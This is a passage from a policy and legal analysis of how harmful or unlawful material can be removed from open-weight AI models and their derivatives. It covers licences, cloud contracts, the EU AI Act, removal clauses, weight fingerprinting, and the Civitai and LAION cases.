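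A more pessimistic argument for a similar policy, published in Lawfare, is that governments can't keep dangerous models away from criminals and should focus on securing computer systems instead. This is persuasive for software, which people can patch, although patching takes time. It is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch the human body against an unknown pathogen.

Critics of hosting these models reply that a determined criminal may be able to remove safeguards without help, but most people can't or won't. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it is "not altogether helpful" for a repository to offer the finished product to everyone, though Woodward accepts that security professionals find such models useful. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, and stresses that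 nobody can control a model after release. As a recent example of misuse, the House report cites public accounts that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Defenders of computer systems may not need unrestricted downloads. Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But Anthropic decided whom to trust, and small organisations or researchers in other countries may not be chosen. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models come to refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" and has called for a middle way in which people can customise a model without removing every safeguard.

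For a repository, the sensible policy is probably to remove derivatives marketed for attacks, screen users before they download other highly capable ones, and leave the thousands of weak ones alone. This would reduce casual misuse with little harm to research. It wouldn't help the security agency much, because the original weights would still contain the dangerous biological knowledge.

### Chinese models inside American products

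A deployer can't respond to a warning about a model it doesn't know it is using. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere as examples. The chairmen warn that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They compare this with the Chinese telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE that Congress later paid $5 billion to replace, and argue that models are harder to trace than equipment on a cell tower.

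According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a US provider's computers, and one of its assistants handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day. Alibaba is the developer, the US provider is the host, and Airbnb is the deployer. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. If someone found dangerous knowledge in Qwen, Airbnb would have no obvious basis for demanding that Alibaba fix it, and Alibaba might never learn which companies to warn.

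*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The most useful one here is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With these lists, an agency could quickly find out which companies rely on a dangerous base model, and those companies would know to replace it. The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Congress has not enacted these proposals.

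The ban would address espionage and dependence on China more than dangerous knowledge. An attacker who doesn't work on a federal contract could still download the weights. The chairmen also want the US to build its own open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones. If an American developer published a model as capable as GLM-5.3, someone could strip its safeguards just as cheaply.

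## Using licences and cloud contracts to require removal

A contract can require a company to remove something when no law does. In the clinic example, the security agency can't rely on a contract because it has none with anyone involved. The clinic is better placed because it has contracts with the consultancy and the cloud company, but its only link to the developer is the licence that came with the weights. Developers write these licences mainly to protect themselves.

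### What a developer can demand under its licence

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed in April 2026, give the developer unusually strong rights over the Gemma models released before Gemma 4. If a user breaks any term, Google may end the agreement. The user must then stop using Gemma and delete every copy of it, and of any derivative, that they have or control. Derivatives include fine-tuned versions and separate models trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma.

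Meta has a similar right under its *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which uses the same wording as the Llama 3.2 licence. A user whose licence ends must "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials", but the clause doesn't mention derivatives. If a fine-tuner has merged its changes into Llama's weights, it probably has to delete the result, which still contains most of Llama. A separate adapter contains only the fine-tuner's changes, so the fine-tuner could argue for keeping it.

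| Licence | Who can end it | Ground | Deadline | What the user must delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, before Gemma 4 | Google | The user broke a term | None stated | All copies and derivatives |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Meta | The user broke a term | None stated | The Llama materials; unclear for adapters |
| Kimi K3 | Nobody | No termination clause | None | Nothing |
| Apache 2.0, including Gemma 4 | Nobody, except for patent rights | The user brings a patent claim over the model | Immediate | Nothing |
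| Plain MIT | Nobody | No termination clause | None | Nothing |

Even Google and Meta can act only against a user who has done something wrong. Suppose the developer in the clinic example used Meta's wording and then discovered that its model had memorised the publisher's novel. The consultancy downloaded the model lawfully and has kept to the terms, so the developer can't make it delete anything.

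The Gemma terms might offer a way around this, because they also forbid any use that breaks the law. If a court followed the Munich judgments and held that the weights contain an unlawful copy of a book, continuing to use the weights could breach the terms, and Google could then demand deletion. But Google would have to argue that its own model was unlawful, which few companies would do willingly.

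A few licences come closer to a duty to accept corrections. Responsible AI licences (RAIL) allow free use except for a list of forbidden uses. The RAIL licence for the first Stable Diffusion model, released in 2022, also required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. A developer that had removed something from its model could cite this clause and ask users to upgrade. But the clause has no deadline, and a consultancy could argue that fine-tuning again for every update was more than a reasonable effort. Google put a similar duty in its first Gemma terms in 2024, but the current terms let Google update Gemma without obliging anyone to install the update.

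Under the 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License, a user who disables a model's safety guardrail without a suitable replacement automatically loses the licence. This is useful against people who strip out safeguards, but it does not address knowledge that was in the weights from the start.

Terms can differ between models from the same company, so anyone relying on a licence needs the one for the exact version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces a newer model outside the Llama family, and the Llama terms may not cover it.

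### Why a permissive licence gives no power of recall

A permissive licence gives everyone permission in advance to use, change and pass on the model, and asks for little more than a copyright notice in return. The *Modified MIT License* (2025), which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used for its Kimi K2 model, includes the standard MIT wording that lets users deal in the software "without restriction". It doesn't require them to delete the model, report where they use it or install a corrected version.

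The Apache 2.0 licence expressly describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence does not, so a developer could try to argue that it may withdraw a free permission. Courts would probably protect users who had already built products on the model. A developer can put stricter terms on its next model, but people who have the old one can keep using it on the old terms.

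Many leading developers have chosen permissive licences. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, and Zhipu did the same with GLM-4.5 that July. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced a move to Apache 2.0, praising its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Such terms help a small consultancy without a legal department, but by adopting them Google gave up its right to make users who break its rules delete the model.

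A developer that cannot recall a model after release has to remove harmful knowledge beforehand. Moonshot did some of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The company cut hacking data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

### Licences that large hosts have to negotiate

Moonshot kept some influence over large hosts through the Kimi K3 licence, published on Hugging Face. The licence grants everyone broad MIT-style rights, but a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The limit applies to all their revenue, so a large cloud company exceeds it even if it earns almost nothing from K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on AI, calls the limit "comically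 low" and reports that almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it.

The condition is clearly meant to make money, but it could also help with removal. Moonshot and each large host have to sign a contract, and Moonshot could use it to require the host to replace a faulty version within, say, two weeks, though it may not ask for this.

If the clinic's assistant used K3, the cloud company would probably need such an agreement, because the company lets the clinic send its own prompts to the model. The clinic would not need one, because the licence exempts products that build a model into particular features for end users, and an assistant for patients seems to be such a product. Moonshot could therefore put pressure on the clinic's host but would have no separate contract with the clinic.

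Amazon uses a similar limit for Ergo, the open-weight coding model it released on 1 December 2026. According to Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need their own contract, while a company that uses Ergo only for a feature such as a support chat does not. Customers in the EU can write to a nearby company, because their licence is with an Amazon subsidiary in Luxembourg, but the licence doesn't specify which country's law or courts would govern a dispute.

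Another of Ergo's terms, which bars users from using the model to reconstruct its training data, could hinder removal. The best evidence that a model has memorised a book comes from getting the model to reproduce it, so a consultancy that ran this test for a publisher might break the licence. Amazon could reasonably say that the rule is meant to protect people whose data is in the training set. A fair version would exempt tests that support a removal request.

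### How restrictions pass to derivatives

A developer that forbids certain uses of its model has to bind people it will never deal with. Google's older Gemma terms do this in two ways. Anyone who uses Gemma agrees to the terms directly, wherever they got their copy. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a derivative must also give the recipient a copy of Google's terms and include the restrictions as an enforceable part of their own agreement with the recipient.

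If the base model in the clinic example were Gemma 3, the consultancy would have to include Google's restrictions in its contract with the clinic. The clinic would probably have to include them in its own terms for patients, because Google's terms count offering a model over the web as distribution.

If the consultancy broke the terms, Google could end its licence and make it delete all copies in its possession or control. That duty arguably doesn't cover the clinic's copy, which is on machines the clinic rents and so under the clinic's control. Google would need a separate ground for acting against the clinic, and it might not know the clinic existed.

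Outsiders such as the patient, the publisher and the agency can't enforce these terms because they never signed them. They can only report a breach to the developer and hope it acts. That may be worth doing if somebody has published a derivative model for attacking computer systems, because the developer then has its own reputation to protect. It is a poor option for the patient, whose problem came from the clinic's records and has nothing to do with the developer's terms.

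These licences may also be hard to enforce. A developer can rely on copyright only if it protects the weights, and it may not, because a training program sets them without a human choosing them. If copyright doesn't apply, the developer has to rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. Someone who got the weights from a friend or a file-sharing site could argue that they never agreed to the licence.

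### What is known about enforcement

Publicly known cases are rare, and they don't suggest that licences are good at getting models deleted.

In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that helped people download the leaked files, and GitHub removed the program. But the weights kept circulating on file-sharing networks, and Meta couldn't identify everybody who already had a copy.

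More recently, in March 2026, people worked out that the coding company Cursor had based its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read blog on language models, records that Moonshot then publicly confirmed an authorised partnership. Willison (2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) also notes that, for Kimi K2, Moonshot's only addition to the MIT licence was a requirement that very large products display the model's name. The argument over Cursor was therefore about credit and commercial permission, and nobody was trying to remove anything, but it shows that outsiders can sometimes identify a base model that a product's maker hasn't advertised.

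Ergo is an early sign that a ban may not be enough on its own. Its terms forbid users from deliberately getting around the model's safeguards, but by 2 December, one day after the release, Cornelißen had found versions on Hugging Face from which someone had removed them. Amazon could send the site a notice about each version, though it has had little time to do so. It would also have to keep looking, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can upload it again.

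### What managed model services offer

For a company that uses a model through a cloud service, the contract with the host matters more than the model's licence. The host can switch a model off for every customer at once. But hosts' standard terms focus on keeping the service running and protecting customers' data, and they hardly mention removing anything from a base model.

The standard business terms of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic generally treat the customer as controller of the data it sends and the vendor as processor. If the customer is a clinic and one of its patients contacts the vendor, the vendor will therefore usually refer the patient back to the clinic.

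Vendors may keep prompts and answers for a while to monitor for abuse. In 2025 the usual limit was 30 days at OpenAI and on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, now part of Foundry. Google reserved the right to log prompts on Vertex AI when its automated checks flagged possible abuse. That September, Anthropic reduced its standard retention period for business customers' API logs to seven days, but it could keep material it had flagged for up to two years. Cornelißen reports that, for Amazon Bedrock, AWS states that it neither stores the data nor trains on it.

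These logs are easy to forget in an erasure request. If the assistant revealed the patient's operation date on 2 March, a log kept for 30 days would still contain that answer on 31 March, even if the consultancy had destroyed the adapter two weeks earlier. The clinic should find out how long its host keeps logs and tell the patient when the host will delete them.

In AWS's EU regions, Ergo is available only through global routing, so AWS may send a request to a data centre anywhere in the world. A clinic that had promised patients their data would stay in the EU couldn't use Ergo through Bedrock without breaking that promise.

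Hosts regularly retire old models, which forces customers to move to newer ones. This is an advantage over open weights if the newer model no longer has the unwanted knowledge. But hosts give notice so that customers have time to adapt. In 2025 AWS promised at least six months' notice on Bedrock, and Anthropic promised at least 60 days for its public models. Both periods are longer than the month a clinic normally has to answer an erasure request.

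Retiring a model also doesn't mean deleting its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised, for reasons unrelated to removal requests, to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A publisher who learns that a vendor has "retired" a model should ask whether the vendor still has the weights and who can use them.

Customers can generally delete the models they have fine-tuned on these services. With a closed base model, the customer usually can't download the fine-tuned weights, so it has to trust the vendor's confirmation that they have been deleted. The clinic's fine-tuned model came from the consultancy, so deleting it from the cloud service leaves at least one copy elsewhere.

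None of this gives a customer the right to have the base model changed. If the publisher's book were in a closed model, the clinic could report it, add a filter or move to a different model. A very large customer might negotiate better terms.

### What Article 25 of the AI Act adds

EU law will soon require some suppliers to cooperate with their customers, even those who can't negotiate for it. Article 25 of the AI Act, which the EU strengthened in 2026, covers high-risk AI systems. It can provide the information and access needed to find the source of a problem, but it doesn't give anyone a right to have knowledge removed.

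Article 25 applies in two situations, one of which is when a company takes over responsibility for somebody else's system, for example by changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That company becomes the system's provider, and the original provider must help it, including by supplying adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

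The other situation is more relevant to a chain of suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service used in it must have a written agreement. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment expressly added AI models to the list of things supplied. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

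This could be a problem for developers of open-weight models. The Kimi K3 licence provides the model "as is" and includes no commitment to help anyone, so it seems unlikely to qualify as the required agreement. Although Moonshot might argue that publishing a file isn't the same as supplying it to a particular company, lawmakers would have had no reason to deny general-purpose models the open-source exemption if publication never counted as supply.

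Ergo's usage policy states that Amazon did not intend, design or test Ergo for uses that Article 6 of the AI Act classes as high-risk. Cornelißen concludes that anyone who builds a high-risk system with it bears the risk alone. That may be true under the contract, but the opt-out in Article 25 covers only the duty to help a company that takes over an existing system, not the separate duty to have a written agreement. A clinic should choose a developer that is willing to sign one rather than be the first to test this point.

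The rules will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An assistant that only books appointments is in neither group. One that the clinic offers for diagnosis could well be a medical device, which gives the clinic a further reason to stop its assistant guessing whether patients have diabetes.

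Even these duties may be narrower for medical devices. Where product law already gives equal protection, the Commission can limit several parts of the Act, including Article 25. It has until August 2027 to set out the details.

If a system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only after a significant change to its design, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This is a sensible way to avoid disrupting existing products, but it could discourage thorough removal. Training a new adapter without one patient's file is unlikely to count as a significant change, but replacing the whole base model might, so a company could choose a filter instead just to avoid the new duties.

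Breaching these parts of Article 25 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for the agreements, but until it does, the companies have to write their own.

### What a removal clause has to settle

The clinic should negotiate terms for removal before it hands over any records. By the time a patient complains, the consultancy may have finished the project and have little interest in helping. The law requires a data processing agreement between the clinic and the consultancy, but a standard one may not mention adapters.

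These terms would suit the clinic's two contracts:

| Point to settle | Consultancy | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | The clinic's written request, without proof that anyone broke the law | The same |
| First response | Help to block the information within one working day | Apply a filter or switch off the adapter within one working day |
| Permanent fix | Deliver a new adapter within 14 days | Install it within one working day |
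| What to delete | The training file, adapter, merged copies, copies saved during training and backups | Old versions, backups and logs containing the information |
| Proof | Version numbers and test results | A list of what it deleted, with expiry dates for the rest |
| Changes to the base model | Tell the clinic within five days if the developer publishes a correction or warning | Give notice before replacing or retiring a model |
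| End of the contract | Return the records and delete all copies; the duty continues while any copy exists | Delete all copies within 30 days |

The most important part of a removal clause is what triggers it. In developers' licences, the trigger is usually a breach by the user, so these licences are of little use here. The clinic needs a right to removal even when nobody is at fault, including when the patient has withdrawn consent.

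The consultancy's and cloud company's deadlines have to fit inside the clinic's own. If the patient writes on 2 March and the clinic forwards the request the next day, the consultancy has until 17 March to deliver a new adapter. The cloud company installs it on 18 March, which leaves the clinic about two weeks to test it and reply by 2 April. If the consultancy had 30 days, its deadline would also fall on 2 April, leaving no time to install and test the adapter.

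The list of things to delete should cover derivatives in Google's broad sense. If the consultancy has used the assistant's answers to train a smaller model, that model may also have learned the operation date. The contract should either forbid such training or include the resulting models in every deletion.

The contract should also fix the number of tests. If a new adapter never gives the date in 100 independent answers, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean answers. These tests take little effort to run, so there is little reason to run only 20. The clinic should choose the questions, since the consultancy could otherwise pick ones that rarely produced the date even before the removal.

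The consultancy will reasonably want some limits on what it promises. It can't guarantee that the base model contains no copied books or dangerous biology, because it didn't choose the training data, but it can agree to test for a particular passage when somebody complains, add a filter, and move the assistant to a different base model within an agreed time if the developer won't fix the problem. It may also want to charge after the first few requests. Computing costs around $800 for a pass over the records, so most of the cost would be staff time, and the clinic could save money by combining requests that arrive in the same month.

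A clause on adapters could read:

> On the clinic's written request, the consultancy will train a replacement adapter without the records the clinic identifies and deliver it within 14 days. It will keep the adapter separate from the base model unless the clinic agrees otherwise in writing. Once the clinic has accepted the replacement, the consultancy will destroy the old adapter, every merged or saved copy, and any model trained on its outputs, and will confirm this in writing, listing the version numbers. It will delete backups within 30 days and will not restore them in the meantime. These duties continue after this contract ends.

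A consultancy that wants the work will probably accept something like this, but a large cloud company probably won't change its standard terms for one clinic. Before signing, the clinic should check that it can switch off an adapter, install another and delete old versions itself. It should also keep its own copy of the training records, the settings and the current adapter, so that if the consultancy goes out of business, another one can rebuild the adapter without the patient's file.

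## Reaching the copies after one company has acted

Once the consultancy has replaced its adapter, the clinic's assistant stops giving the patient's operation date. But the old adapter may survive in a backup, on an engineer's laptop or inside a merged model that somebody has shared. The publisher has a similar problem on a far larger scale, because releasing corrected base weights doesn't change existing copies or the models derived from them.

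The patient's data has probably reached only a few companies, whose contracts and storage records should show where most of the copies are. The publisher may have to look for thousands of derivatives made by people who have never dealt with the developer.

### From the first removal to the last reply

1. Before anyone deletes the faulty version, record how to recognise it. Keep its version number, its file hash (a short code computed from the file's contents) and, if possible, a sample of its weights too small to run. Without these, nobody can check later whether a file found elsewhere is the same model.
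2. List everyone who received it, using contracts, download logs and deployment records.
3. Search public repositories for copies that nobody listed.
4. Notify each holder. Identify the faulty version, offer a replacement, set a date for the reply and ask who else received a copy.
5. Log the replies, and search again after a few weeks in case somebody has uploaded the model again.

| Possible copy | Likely holder | How to find it | What to ask for |
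|---|---|---|---|
| Backup or cloud snapshot | Consultancy, cloud company | Storage records, file hash | Deletion, or the date when it expires |
| Mirror on another site | Repository, often with an anonymous uploader | File hash | Takedown |
| Compressed version | Anyone who wanted a smaller model | Base-model tag, comparison of weights | A new version made from the corrected model |
| Merge | Hobbyist or company | Comparison with each suspected parent | Withdrawal, or a new merge |
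| Adapter trained on a faulty base model | Fine-tuner | Tag, configuration file | A move to the corrected base model |
| Model trained on the first one's answers | Customer or competitor | Contracts, tests of its answers | Test results, then retraining if needed |

For the patient's data, GDPR already makes the clinic notify recipients. The consultancy could write on its behalf:

> Our records show that you received version 1.3 of the clinic adapter on 12 January. It contains personal data that the clinic must erase. Please delete it, along with any merged or compressed versions and any backups. Please tell us by 25 March what you deleted, when any remaining backups will expire and whether you gave a copy to anyone else. We have attached the file's hash and can supply version 1.4.

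The log should have separate labels for "deleted and checked", "deleted, according to the holder", "refused" and "no reply". If it labels all four "notified", the clinic can't tell how many copies remain.

### Base-model tags and other paperwork

The easiest way to find derivatives on Hugging Face is the base-model tag, where an uploader can name the model they started from. The tag is optional and nobody verifies it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models, or 29.6%. Some of the untagged models aren't derivatives, so the share of derivatives with the tag must be higher, but these totals aren't enough to calculate it.

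Popular models are much better documented than others. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, report that more than half of the models on Hugging Face have no model card, the page where an uploader describes a model. Of the 500 most downloaded models, 498 had a card in January 2026, though many were incomplete, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found 2,942,466 public models on the site, only 97,940 of which had more than 100 downloads. A publisher with limited time should start with those 97,940.

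Tags become less useful with each generation of derivatives. If half of all uploaders declare the immediate parent, someone following tags will find half of the first generation, a quarter of the second and an eighth of the third.

Other files can fill some of the gaps. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot, which still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, apparently its parent. The researchers used configuration files and tags from 317,133 language models to predict missing details, such as whether somebody had fine-tuned or compressed the parent. This increased the number of chains they could describe from 31,795 to 131,788. The method mainly shows how people made a derivative whose parent is already known, so it won't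 find a derivative that somebody has deliberately hidden.

The text of a model card is often the best clue to which base model a derivative came from. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a program on 2,055 links between derivatives and their base models. The program ranked the right base model first 44% of the time when it used only the pattern of connections among items on the site. When the researchers moved any models mentioned in the card to the top of the program's list, its average score rose from 0.55 to 0.83. A score of 1 means the right model always came first, and 0.5 is the score if it always came second.

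### Comparing files and weights

A file hash can identify a copy of a model even when the uploader has lied about it or given it a meaningless name. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single number in the weights produces a different one. Matching hashes therefore works for finding mirrors and backups, but not compressed versions, merges or models that somebody has trained further.

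Comparing model weights can find many of these copies. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples the same positions in each model's weights and compares them. For a model with seven billion parameters, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes. In a test on 13 derivatives whose makers had documented the parent, it chose the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also gave no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs.

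These results are excellent, but the test was small. Even with 13 successes out of 13, the true success rate could be as low as about 79%, and even with no errors in 107, the false-match rate could be as high as 2.8%. At a 2.8% false-match rate, comparing one base model with all 97,940 of the more popular models on Hugging Face would produce about 2,700 false matches, so someone should check each match before sending a notice.

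The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model. The maker of Monarch-7B had published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three models, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But the user has to supply a list of possible parents, and the estimates can be misleading if that list is incomplete.

Somebody who wants to hide a copy can rearrange its weights without changing its answers. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a comparison that withstands the simplest ways of doing this. A language model consists of many blocks, each of which adds a correction to the signal passing through it. In the part of the block they compare, a matrix *W*₁ converts the signal into a set of hidden values, and a matrix *W*₂ converts these back into a correction. The method has three steps:

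1. Calculate the product *M* = *W*₂*W*₁ for each block.
2. Subtract the average of *M*'s diagonal entries from each of those entries. This takes out a pattern that unrelated models also develop during training.
3. Measure how closely the remainder matches the corresponding block in the other model, then average over all blocks. The result is close to 1 for close relatives and close to 0 for unrelated models.

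Shuffling the hidden values changes *W*₁ to *PW*₁ and *W*₂ to *W*₂*P*ᵀ, where *P* is the matrix that does the shuffling. Because *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix, *M* and the score stay the same.

Compared with Llama 2 7B, the official chat version scored 0.995. Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape scored 0.0004 or less. The method also separated related from unrelated models perfectly in a test of 45 pairs, but the models in that test had only about 30 million parameters each.

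The test works only if both models have the same number of layers and the same width. The tester also needs both sets of weights, so an outsider can't check a model that is available only through a service. The score doesn't show which model came first, so a publisher would have to establish that from release dates or other records.

A high similarity score can still be disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative. Bin Adil and Aamir describe their tool's results as "statistically consistent with derivation", and a notice could sensibly use the same phrase.

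### Testing what a suspected copy does

Neither kind of weight comparison can detect distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on an old one's answers. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, distilled models scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models.

Testers have to look at behaviour instead. General comparisons of behaviour are less reliable for showing that one model was derived from another, because unrelated models can give similar answers. On the same 45 pairs, a method called IPGuard ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 91% of the time.

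A publisher requesting removal often doesn't need to know which model a copy descends from. It can give the copy the prompts from the original notice, and if the copy recites the book, the publisher has grounds for a notice regardless of the copy's origin. As with any test of this kind, the book may still be in the weights even if the model doesn't recite it.

Hosts can run such tests on a large scale. In August 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin's organisation, AI Forensics, built a prototype that automatically checks whether a demo on Hugging Face can make sexual images of people without their consent. The prototype found demos that could do this, and it did not rely on their labels. This weakens Hugging Face's argument that checking prompts or outputs across the whole site is impossible, since the company could test demos before people use them.

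### The models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face

In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before the models disappeared. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and the announcement sped up their work. Somebody also wrote software to copy models to Hugging Face in batches.

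The copies were hard to recognise because they had names like "LORA" or "Test model". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* explains how a reporter found them that July. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinić of the University of Zurich had collected data on more than 230,000 Civitai models for the study they later published as *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (2026). They gave the reporter a spreadsheet listing the names, old addresses and file hashes of deleted models. The archivists had built a website where people could enter any of these details and get a link to the new copy. The reporter entered the researchers' data there and found over 5,000 models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the 50,000 or more that Civitai had deleted.

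Hugging Face didn't respond to 404 Media. Its content policy didn't explicitly ban models that imitate real people, so moderators had little basis for removing a model with a generic name and an empty description. When Transformer sent the company a list of addresses later that month, Hugging Face removed some of the models but not all. It didn't ban the accounts that had uploaded many of them, and Transformer soon found more models for making sexual deepfakes on the same accounts.

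Hugging Face could probably have done much better with the information it had. The archive identified models by hash, which suggests that many files were unchanged. The company could have checked its files against the researchers' list, removed the matches and blocked them from being uploaded again. An uploader could get around this by altering a file slightly, but would have to do so for every model. Reviewing an uploader's other files would also have helped.

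A year later, Senator Maggie Hassan still had to ask Hugging Face, in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee, how someone can report that a hosted tool has made intimate images of them. In 2025 the company had told Transformer that people could report content on the site or email its safety team. Neither option helps much if a woman doesn't know that a file called "Test model" imitates her.

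### The LAION-5B dataset and the models trained on it

LAION-5B was a dataset of billions of links to web images, with accompanying text, that developers used to train image models such as Stable Diffusion. The German nonprofit LAION had filtered it for child abuse material before release. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* revealed that the filtering had missed hundreds of known abuse images. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'*, there were more than 3,000 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed about a third of them.

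LAION promptly withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 issued a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion image-text pairs. The Decoder notes that people with older copies can use the new version's metadata to find and delete the material LAION removed. LAION also removed photographs of children found by Human Rights Watch (2024), whose investigations identified 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children.

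This is about as good as a correction to a dataset can be, though it depends on people choosing to clean their copies. The correction did not change models that developers had already trained. The Stanford researchers identified an old version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told Fortune (2023), because many people had the model on their own machines.

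Runway removed the old model from Hugging Face in August 2024, eight months after the dataset was withdrawn. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, praised LAION's improvements and called for withdrawing other "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images.

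Removing a base model may make it harder for newcomers to use its adapters, but fully fine-tuned derivatives work without it. Horwitz and colleagues found that only around half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4 were adapters, so many could keep working after the original was removed.

In late 2026, the cleaned dataset is available, but models trained on the old one still circulate. In September, Pirate Face listed several models trained on part of the original dataset. It shares models through users' own computers so that no single host can delete them. The listed models match pictures with text and don't generate images, but the same distribution method would work for image generators.

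### How many derivatives a notice might reach

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has published corrected weights, but 1,000 derivatives of the old weights exist, 800 on public repositories and 200 on private machines. Half of the public derivatives declare their base model, and the holder or host acts on 60% of notices.

The number of derivatives corrected or removed is *N* × *p* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *w*] × *r*, where *N* is the total number of derivatives, *p* is the share that are public, *d* is the share of public derivatives that declare the base model, *w* is the share of undeclared public derivatives that a search finds, and *r* is the share of notices that lead to correction or removal.

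| Approach | Notices sent | Corrected or removed | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use tags only | 400 | 240 | 24% |
| Use tags, and raise the response rate to 90% | 400 | 360 | 36% |
| Add a weight comparison that finds 90% of the undeclared ones | 760 | 456 | 46% |
| Do both | 760 | 684 | 68% |

With these numbers, better searching would reach more copies than better responses would. Even perfect searching and perfect responses would reach only 80% of copies, because nobody can search private machines.

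Whether 68% is good depends on the harm. If a few popular derivatives account for most use, the publisher can stop most of the copying by reaching those first. The security agency gains much less, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs only one of the 316 derivatives that remain.

### What stays behind when the model is closed

The developer of a closed model can change it for every user without having to find them, as OpenAI did when it reversed its GPT-4o update. If a cloud company runs its own copy, the developer needs that company's help but knows whom to ask.

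Copies of the material can remain in retired weights and hosts' logs. Business customers may be using an older version while they prepare to switch, or may be using a model fine-tuned from it. Anyone who trained another model on the old one's answers may also have a copy that the developer can't reach and may not know about.

Outsiders can't compare the weights, so they can check a correction only by sending the same prompts to each version still available. A publisher that is promised a correction should ask for a list of those versions, including fine-tuned ones, with the date each will be updated or withdrawn.

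## Who pays when removal fails, and who should have to act

Suppose the consultancy confirms that it has destroyed the old adapter, but it still has a backup. Two months later an engineer restores the backup after a fault, and the assistant gives the patient's operation date to a neighbour who typed in the patient's name. Another erasure request can't undo the disclosure, so the patient wants compensation.

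### Compensation under the GDPR

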